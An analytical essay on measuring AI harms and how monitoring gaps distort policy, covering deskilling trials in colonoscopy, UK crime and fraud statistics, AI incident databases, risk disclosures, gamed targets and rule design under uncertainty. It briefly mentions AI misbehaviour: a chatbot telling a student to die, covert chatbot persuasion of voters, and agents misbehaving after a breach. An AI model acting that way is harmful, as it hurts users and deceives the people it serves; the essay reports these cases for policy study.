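| Choice | Proposal | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Adenoma detection with AI off on randomly chosen days, along with inspection time | Doctors might save easy cases for days without AI, or simply hurry |
| In whom | Experienced doctors and trainees, reported separately | A trainee's normal progress can hide an effect of AI |
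| How often | Twice before AI arrives, then every six months for at least three years | One early measurement may be unusually high |
| Comparison | Centres that get AI later, in random order | Changes in patients or workload can look like skill loss |
| Extra check | The same doctors review recorded examinations without AI | Patients differ from one period to the next |

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 25 percent, a study needs about 3,400 unassisted examinations in each period. That would take three months at 17 centres like the Polish ones, working at their pace before AI was introduced. Allowing for differences between doctors would raise the number. The Polish study was barely large enough to detect a six-point drop, and studies of that size often overestimate an effect when they find a significant one.

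Such an indicator could supply the relative risk needed to calculate an attributable fraction. Suppose 40 percent of patients have an adenoma. At the Polish detection rates, doctors missed an adenoma in 11.6 percent of patients before AI was introduced and 17.6 percent afterwards, a relative risk of about 1.5. If doctors who use AI on other days perform half of a country's unassisted examinations, AI would account for about a fifth of the patients whose adenomas are missed across all unassisted examinations. Allowing only for chance error in the measured drop in detection, that share could be anywhere from 6 to 31 percent. If the rush of patients caused the drop, the true share is zero.

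Switching AI off could itself harm patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports a review of 44 trials that found a detection rate of 44.7 percent with AI and 36.7 percent without. Testing doctors on recorded examinations avoids this risk, but doctors who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than usual. A health service could test doctors on recordings every six months and schedule days without AI less often, mainly to check that results on the recordings predict real performance.

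### Slow effects, spillovers and benefits

Short trials can miss slow effects. Eight weeks of covert persuasion showed no sign of a growing effect, but this is weak evidence about what would happen over eight years. The best remedy is to keep the original groups and measure them again later. Even if the waiting group gets AI after a year, it will always have had a year less of it, so a later comparison can reveal an effect that builds up slowly. Researchers also need early measurements, because a later comparison would miss an effect that levels off within a few months.

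People who use AI can also affect people who don't. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports on a randomized trial in which teachers' use of AI reduced their students' motivation. A trial that compared only the teachers' working hours would have recorded a benefit. Researchers can capture such effects by randomizing whole classes, schools or towns and measuring everyone in them, but the estimates are less precise, as the Maryland trial shows. To separate direct from indirect effects, researchers could give AI to a quarter of the people in some towns and three-quarters in others, then compare the non-users in the two kinds of town.

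Almost everyone may soon have some exposure to AI. Air pollution researchers have always worked under this condition, since nobody breathes perfectly clean air. They compare more and less polluted places and estimate deaths relative to a chosen low level. AI researchers could similarly compare people who use AI for ten minutes a day with people who use it for three hours, provided that something close to random, such as the order of a rollout, determined the difference. This would show the effect of using AI more, but not the effect of using it at all. To measure the second effect, governments would need to act while some people are still unexposed, by arranging rollouts in which some groups wait for access.

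The hardest objection to answer is that a harm may come with a larger benefit. Suppose AI raises detection by eight percentage points when it is on, as in the trials Zhou cites, and lowers it by six points when it is off. If the eight points are measured from doctors' performance before AI, patients gain on average when doctors use AI in more than 43 percent of examinations. But if Budzyń and colleagues are right that the unassisted doctors in those trials had already got worse, assisted detection is only two points above the original level, and patients gain on average only when doctors use AI in more than 75 percent of examinations. An analyst who weighs the benefit against the harm therefore has to measure both from the same baseline.

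AI can also replace another source of harm. A voter persuaded by a chatbot might otherwise have been persuaded by a television advertisement, so removing the chatbot might change less than the trial suggests. Decisions about whether to keep using AI should rest on the net figure, but health services should still publish the losses separately, because the patients whose adenomas are missed when AI is off are different from those who benefit from it.

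## How gaps in monitoring distort policy

Governments use statistics to allocate money and inspectors and to decide which laws to pass, so they can neglect problems that the statistics miss. The clearest cases come from crime, where analysts can compare victim surveys with police counts.

### Unmeasured harms get few resources

Officials who allocate money according to recorded harm will give too little to harms that go unrecorded. CREST, a British centre for security research, warns that police may underestimate crime in places where few people report it. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 crimes a year, and residents report 60 percent of them in one district and 30 percent in the other. A force that allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send two-thirds of its patrols to the first district, where officers will find and record more crimes. Software trained on those records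 will then recommend sending even more patrols there.

The national crime survey for England and Wales began in 1981 but left out most fraud. By its count, crime peaked in 1995 and then fell for two decades. In October 2015, interviewers started asking about fraud and computer misuse, such as hacking and viruses. For the year to September 2016, the first full year of answers, the Office for National Statistics reported 3.6 million frauds, more than any other type of crime, and 2.0 million computer offences. Adding these to the 6.2 million other crimes raised the total by 90 percent to 11.8 million.

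The statisticians warned against comparing the new total with earlier ones. They also asked only half the sample the new questions, in case these affected answers to the old ones.

Crime had fallen, but the old series may have exaggerated the fall. According to the figures that the Office for National Statistics now uses, there were 19.5 million thefts, violent offences and incidents of criminal damage in 1995. The total for the year to March 2017, including fraud and computer misuse, was 11.2 million. That is a fall of about 43 percent even if there was no fraud in 1995. Excluding fraud and computer misuse, the fall is 69 percent. The true figure is unknown because nobody measured fraud in 1995.

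Fraud's share of the crimes in the survey has since grown from 31 percent in the year to September 2016 to 45 percent in the year to September 2025, according to the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026). The latest figures, for the year to June 2026, show 4.5 million frauds among 9.7 million crimes, or 46 percent.

Fraud accounts for a far smaller share of police effort than of crime. *A ‘victimless crime’?* (Skidmore, 2025) counted 866 economic crime officers in March 2021, or 0.64 percent of the workforce, when fraud made up 42 percent of crime. *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (Knowles, 2026) reports a law firm's analysis of Home Office data, which found 1,970 full-time economic crime staff in 2025. That was about 0.8 percent of the 235,773 police workers listed for March 2025 in the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026). The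 two counts don't show that the share grew, because they cover different groups of staff and the law firm's count was already 1,618 in 2020.

A crime's share of police effort need not match its share of all crime. A murder takes far more work than a cloned bank card, and 70 percent of frauds have an international element, which often puts the offender out of reach. Counting only specialists also understates the effort spent on fraud, because general detectives handled all or most fraud investigations in 22 of 32 forces surveyed. Virgin Media O2, a telecoms company that would benefit if police did more about fraud, commissioned Skidmore's report. Even so, the police consider only 3.5 percent of reported frauds suitable for investigation, and victims report less than a third of frauds.

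The missing statistics can't be the whole explanation, because fraud remained a low priority long after the survey began to count it. Prosecutions have fallen by 56 percent since 2015, the year the questions were added. In 2022, the National Audit Office still concluded that the government didn't know the full scale of the threat. Sky News' *Why Britain's most common crime has been poorly investigated for decades* (2026) quotes a detective who said fraud doesn't "bang, bleed or shout", and mentions a review that blamed poor investment and technology. The government now plans to spend over £250 million between 2026 and 2029 on fighting fraud, which it estimates cost at least £14.4 billion in 2023–24. The survey gave critics a number to use, but a plan on this scale took another ten years. Emotional dependence on chatbots, which has no comparable survey, could wait longer for a policy response.

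### Better detection looks like rising danger

Police in England and Wales recorded 10 percent more robberies in the year to June 2026 than in the year before. Robberies of individuals fell by 7 percent, but robberies of businesses rose by 67 percent, to 31,089, after an April 2025 clarification that someone who steals from a shop and threatens a guard has committed robbery. Fraud reports from the banking industry body UK Finance rose by 79 percent in the same year, which the Office for National Statistics attributes mainly to UK Finance's closer contact with its members.

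Clubic (2026) reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, which can search code for flaws much faster than people can. Flaws exist before anyone records them, so the count partly measures how hard people are looking. When AI finds a flaw and a developer fixes it, the count goes up even though the software is safer than before.

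The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent, but the danger may still have grown, because 1.4 percent of 100,000 is 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. If AI had mainly turned up obscure flaws that attackers ignore, the share should have halved. Some of the increase may be due to security firms getting better at noticing attacks. On the other hand, attackers have had little time to exploit flaws recorded in October or November, so the final share for 2026 may be higher.

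The two figures are useful for different decisions. Software companies need enough staff to handle 100,000 reports, while a government agency that issues urgent warnings should focus on the 1,400. A minister who took the total as proof that AI had made software twice as dangerous might restrict the tools that find flaws, while attackers would keep using theirs.

Keeping search effort constant is one way to tell whether danger has risen or detection has improved. A security agency could run the same tools for the same number of hours on a random sample of new programs each year. If it found twice as many flaws per program, the software would have got worse. The same method applies when developers search their logs for misbehaving agents, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face breach. Without it, a regulator who ranked companies by the number of incidents they disclosed would put the most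 diligent ones at the bottom.

### Categories determine what officials can find

The labels in an incident database also influence policy, because an official who wants to know how AI harms workers has to search by the categories its designers chose. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched AIM and the AIID this way in August 2024.

AIM had one relevant label, which marked workers as people affected by an incident. It returned 600 incidents for the United States since January 2023. The label covered both people whose jobs AI had changed or replaced and engineers under pressure to build AI, although the two groups need quite different policies. AIM marked 35 percent of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25 percent of all its incidents.

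The AIID had no label for workers. Ledford downloaded its 721 incidents and searched the news reports for seven terms, including "hiring", "workplace" and "compensation". The search returned 126 incidents, of which 57 turned out on reading to involve harm or risk to workers. "Scheduling" returned only six incidents, all relevant. "Compensation" returned 33, but only 11 were relevant, because the word also appears in stories about payments to consumers. Most news reports on the 57 incidents contained none of the seven terms. A journalist may cover a warehouse robot that injures someone as a technology story and barely mention working conditions.

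AIM's worker incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, and many concerned copyright and the use of performers' likenesses, which had received heavy press coverage during the Hollywood strikes. Construction and the food industry had few or no worker incidents. An official who set priorities from this list would start with actors and might never address construction workers, although the difference could come entirely from what newspapers cover.

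Ledford concludes that neither database describes labour harms well enough to support policy. That is fair, with some reservations. The figure of 57 depends on one researcher's definition, which left out speculative harms and the administration of unemployment benefits. The study also didn't examine whether any government had used these databases to set priorities, and both databases have changed since 2024. But better labels would only partly solve the problem. When software gradually cuts a driver's hours, there may be no single event for a database to record, so officials would need to survey workers.

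### An empty record looks like safety

If AIM lists no harm to construction workers, there may have been none, or nobody may have reported any. Suppose 20 workers are harmed and each has a 2 percent chance of appearing in a database. The database will be empty about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). If each had a 50 percent chance, it would be empty about once in a million. An empty record is therefore good evidence of safety only when someone has searched thoroughly. Even an official system's empty record can be weak evidence. Ontario's vaccine surveillance, for example, received no reports of a known side effect.

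Investors face the same problem with company filings, which have to cover only material risks, those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues published a comparison of AI incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies, sorting both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

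| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet's filings did not mention a comparable risk before or afterwards. Both incidents harmed people outside the company, but the lost traffic in Turkey was less likely to cost shareholders money.

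The 50 percent result depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With seven broad types instead of 24, the share that companies had failed to disclose was 42 percent. If a warning about any AI harm counted, it would still be 26 percent. Almost half of the valid matches were also weak, because they rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which share prices reacted less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. That suggests investors pay attention to these warnings and are more surprised by an incident when there was no warning. Allmendinger and colleagues didn't test whether investors assume a company is safe if it discloses no risk.

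Requiring every company to disclose AI risks might not help much. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. Cybersecurity warnings also spread after official guidance in 2011. Companies began to warn of attacks regardless of their actual exposure, and the warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would suffer a breach. Disclosure of past events seems to work better. Injuries fell after American mine operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

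### Penalties change what people report

People who are judged by a number they also produce have a reason to change how they count. British police forces used to have targets for reducing recorded crime. An officer could help meet one by preventing burglaries, but also by recording an attempted burglary as criminal damage. A House of Commons committee concluded in *Caught Red-Handed* (2014) that targets based on recorded crime gave police an incentive to misrecord it. Inspectors estimated in *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014) that forces had failed to record 19 percent of the crimes people reported to them. Poor training and supervision also contributed. In January 2014, the statistics regulator withdrew its accreditation from police figures.

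Police forces then came under pressure to record more crime. In November 2015, inspectors told chief constables that they would start unannounced checks of crime recording. Recorded violence rose by 22 percent in the year to September 2016, while the crime survey found no significant change. The Office for National Statistics attributed most of the rise to changes in recording and the inclusion of more harassment offences. Someone relying only on the police figures would have seen an improvement while the targets were in force, then a crisis once the inspections began.

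Gaming a target can leave traces in the data. English ambulance services once had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes services whose records showed many arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over. Traffic doesn't produce that pattern, and some services had in fact "corrected" their times. An AI regulator could look for the same pattern. If the law required companies to report losses above $1 million, a cluster of losses at $950,000 would deserve an audit.

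AI companies can lower the number of incidents they report without reducing harm, by defining an incident narrowly, keeping logs for a shorter time or searching them less often. A fine for each reported incident would encourage all three, while a fine for failing to search or report would discourage them. Regulators will sometimes have to punish the harm itself, but they can base the penalty on an investigation rather than on the companies' incident counts.

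Another remedy is to judge people by a number they can't influence. The British government wants to halve violence against women and girls in a decade and will track its progress mainly through survey answers, which police can't alter. But surveys have weaknesses too. The share of people who said they had experienced domestic abuse rose from 7.8 to 9.6 percent in the year to March 2026. According to the Office for National Statistics, some of the increase was real, but a new questionnaire probably affected its size.

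### Whether to act before good measures exist

These distortions make it hard for governments to decide when to act on harms they can't yet measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change faster than researchers can gather evidence about their risks. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

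*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to study and publish. If a regulator can't act without proof, a company can protect itself from regulation by not looking for harm or not publishing what it finds. The paper compares this with the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s, when calls for more evidence helped to delay regulation. It recommends that governments start with rules that produce evidence, and lists 15 goals for such rules.

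The opposite worry is that governments will write rules in response to anecdotes or misleading counts. The jump in AI-related reports of child abuse material in 2025 could easily have led to a law against AI-generated images, although most of the increase came from false alarms in Amazon's scan of its training data. Hasty action can also do harm, as when flu vaccination fell in Israel after the health ministry suspended its campaign. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that AI policy should rest on a scientific understanding of the risks and how to reduce them.

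Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency and better monitoring of AI in use, so the two papers differ mainly on what governments should do in the meantime. How much proof of harm governments should need before acting depends on the kind of rule. A duty to keep logs or report incidents costs relatively little and is useful even if the harm turns out to be rare, so it shouldn't require much proof. A ban on a product should require more, because it can deprive millions of people of something that helps them. The standard should also be lower when waiting could cause irreversible damage.

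The comparison with tobacco is limited because, by the mid-1960s, researchers had strong independent evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, which the industry disputed. For many AI harms, no such evidence exists yet, and a company that says so may be right. That lack of evidence strengthens the case for collecting data.

### Rules that work under uncertainty

Governments can choose rules that do reasonably well whether a harm proves large or small. Suppose an AI harm costs either $1 million or $100 million a year, and nobody knows which. A safety rule would halve the harm but cost companies $10 million a year. A year of compulsory data collection would cost $1 million and show which figure is right. The table totals the harm and the costs over five years, in millions of dollars.

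| Policy | If the harm is small | If the harm is large |
|---|---|---|
| No rule and no data | 5 | 500 |
| Permanent rule at once | 52.5 | 300 |
| Data first, then the rule if needed | 6 | 341 |
| Rule and data at once, with the rule expiring after a year unless the harm is large | 15.5 | 301 |

The expiring rule is never the cheapest choice, but in either case it costs at most $10.5 million more than the cheapest. Collecting data first could cost up to $41 million more than the cheapest choice, a permanent rule up to $47.5 million more, and doing nothing up to $200 million more. The result depends on how easily companies can adopt a rule and then drop it. If they also had to spend more than about $30 million preparing for the expiring rule, collecting data first would become the safer choice.

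A government can also decide in advance what it will do if an indicator passes a certain threshold. This makes it harder to change the standard once the results are known. The threshold has to account for the margin of error, and how it does so affects companies' incentives. Suppose a chatbot company must add safeguards if more than 0.05 percent of conversations go badly, and the true rate is 0.03 percent. The table shows what reviewers would typically find in random samples of two sizes.

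| Conversations reviewed | Bad conversations found | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.006% to 0.088% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 0.020% to 0.043% |

If the rule applies only when the whole range is above 0.05 percent, a company with a dangerous chatbot benefits from a small sample, because a small sample gives a wide range, which will rarely lie entirely above the threshold. Applying the rule unless the whole range is below 0.05 percent would give a company with a safe chatbot a reason to pay for the larger sample. This would address much of Casper and colleagues' concern, because missing evidence would count against the company that could have supplied it. But small companies may not have 100,000 conversations to review, so they might need a higher threshold or a pooled study. Because the threshold carries a penalty, someone other than the company should draw the sample.

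Governments can impose duties to collect data before they set any threshold. British fraud policy is moving in this direction. The Home Office has committed £31 million to a centre where police, intelligence agencies, banks, and telecoms and technology companies will share information about online crime. Skidmore goes further and recommends a legal duty for companies to share data that could help to prevent or investigate fraud. For AI, the most useful duties would cover denominators as well as incidents and specify how long companies must keep their logs. Such duties have drawbacks, especially for privacy, so a government should say in advance which decision the data will inform and stop collecting the data if they don't help.

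Expiry dates help prevent rules from lasting longer than they are needed, but legislators often renew the rules anyway. The US Congress set an end date for 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A review works better if the law specifies what evidence would justify renewal, such as a comparison between places that adopted the rule early and late, and funds the collection of that evidence from the start.

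An expiry date can also reward companies for withholding data. If a rule lapses whenever the evidence is incomplete, a company that opposes it only has to hold back its data until the deadline. The law could instead extend the rule automatically for any company that hasn't supplied the required data, and let it lapse for the others unless the results support renewal.
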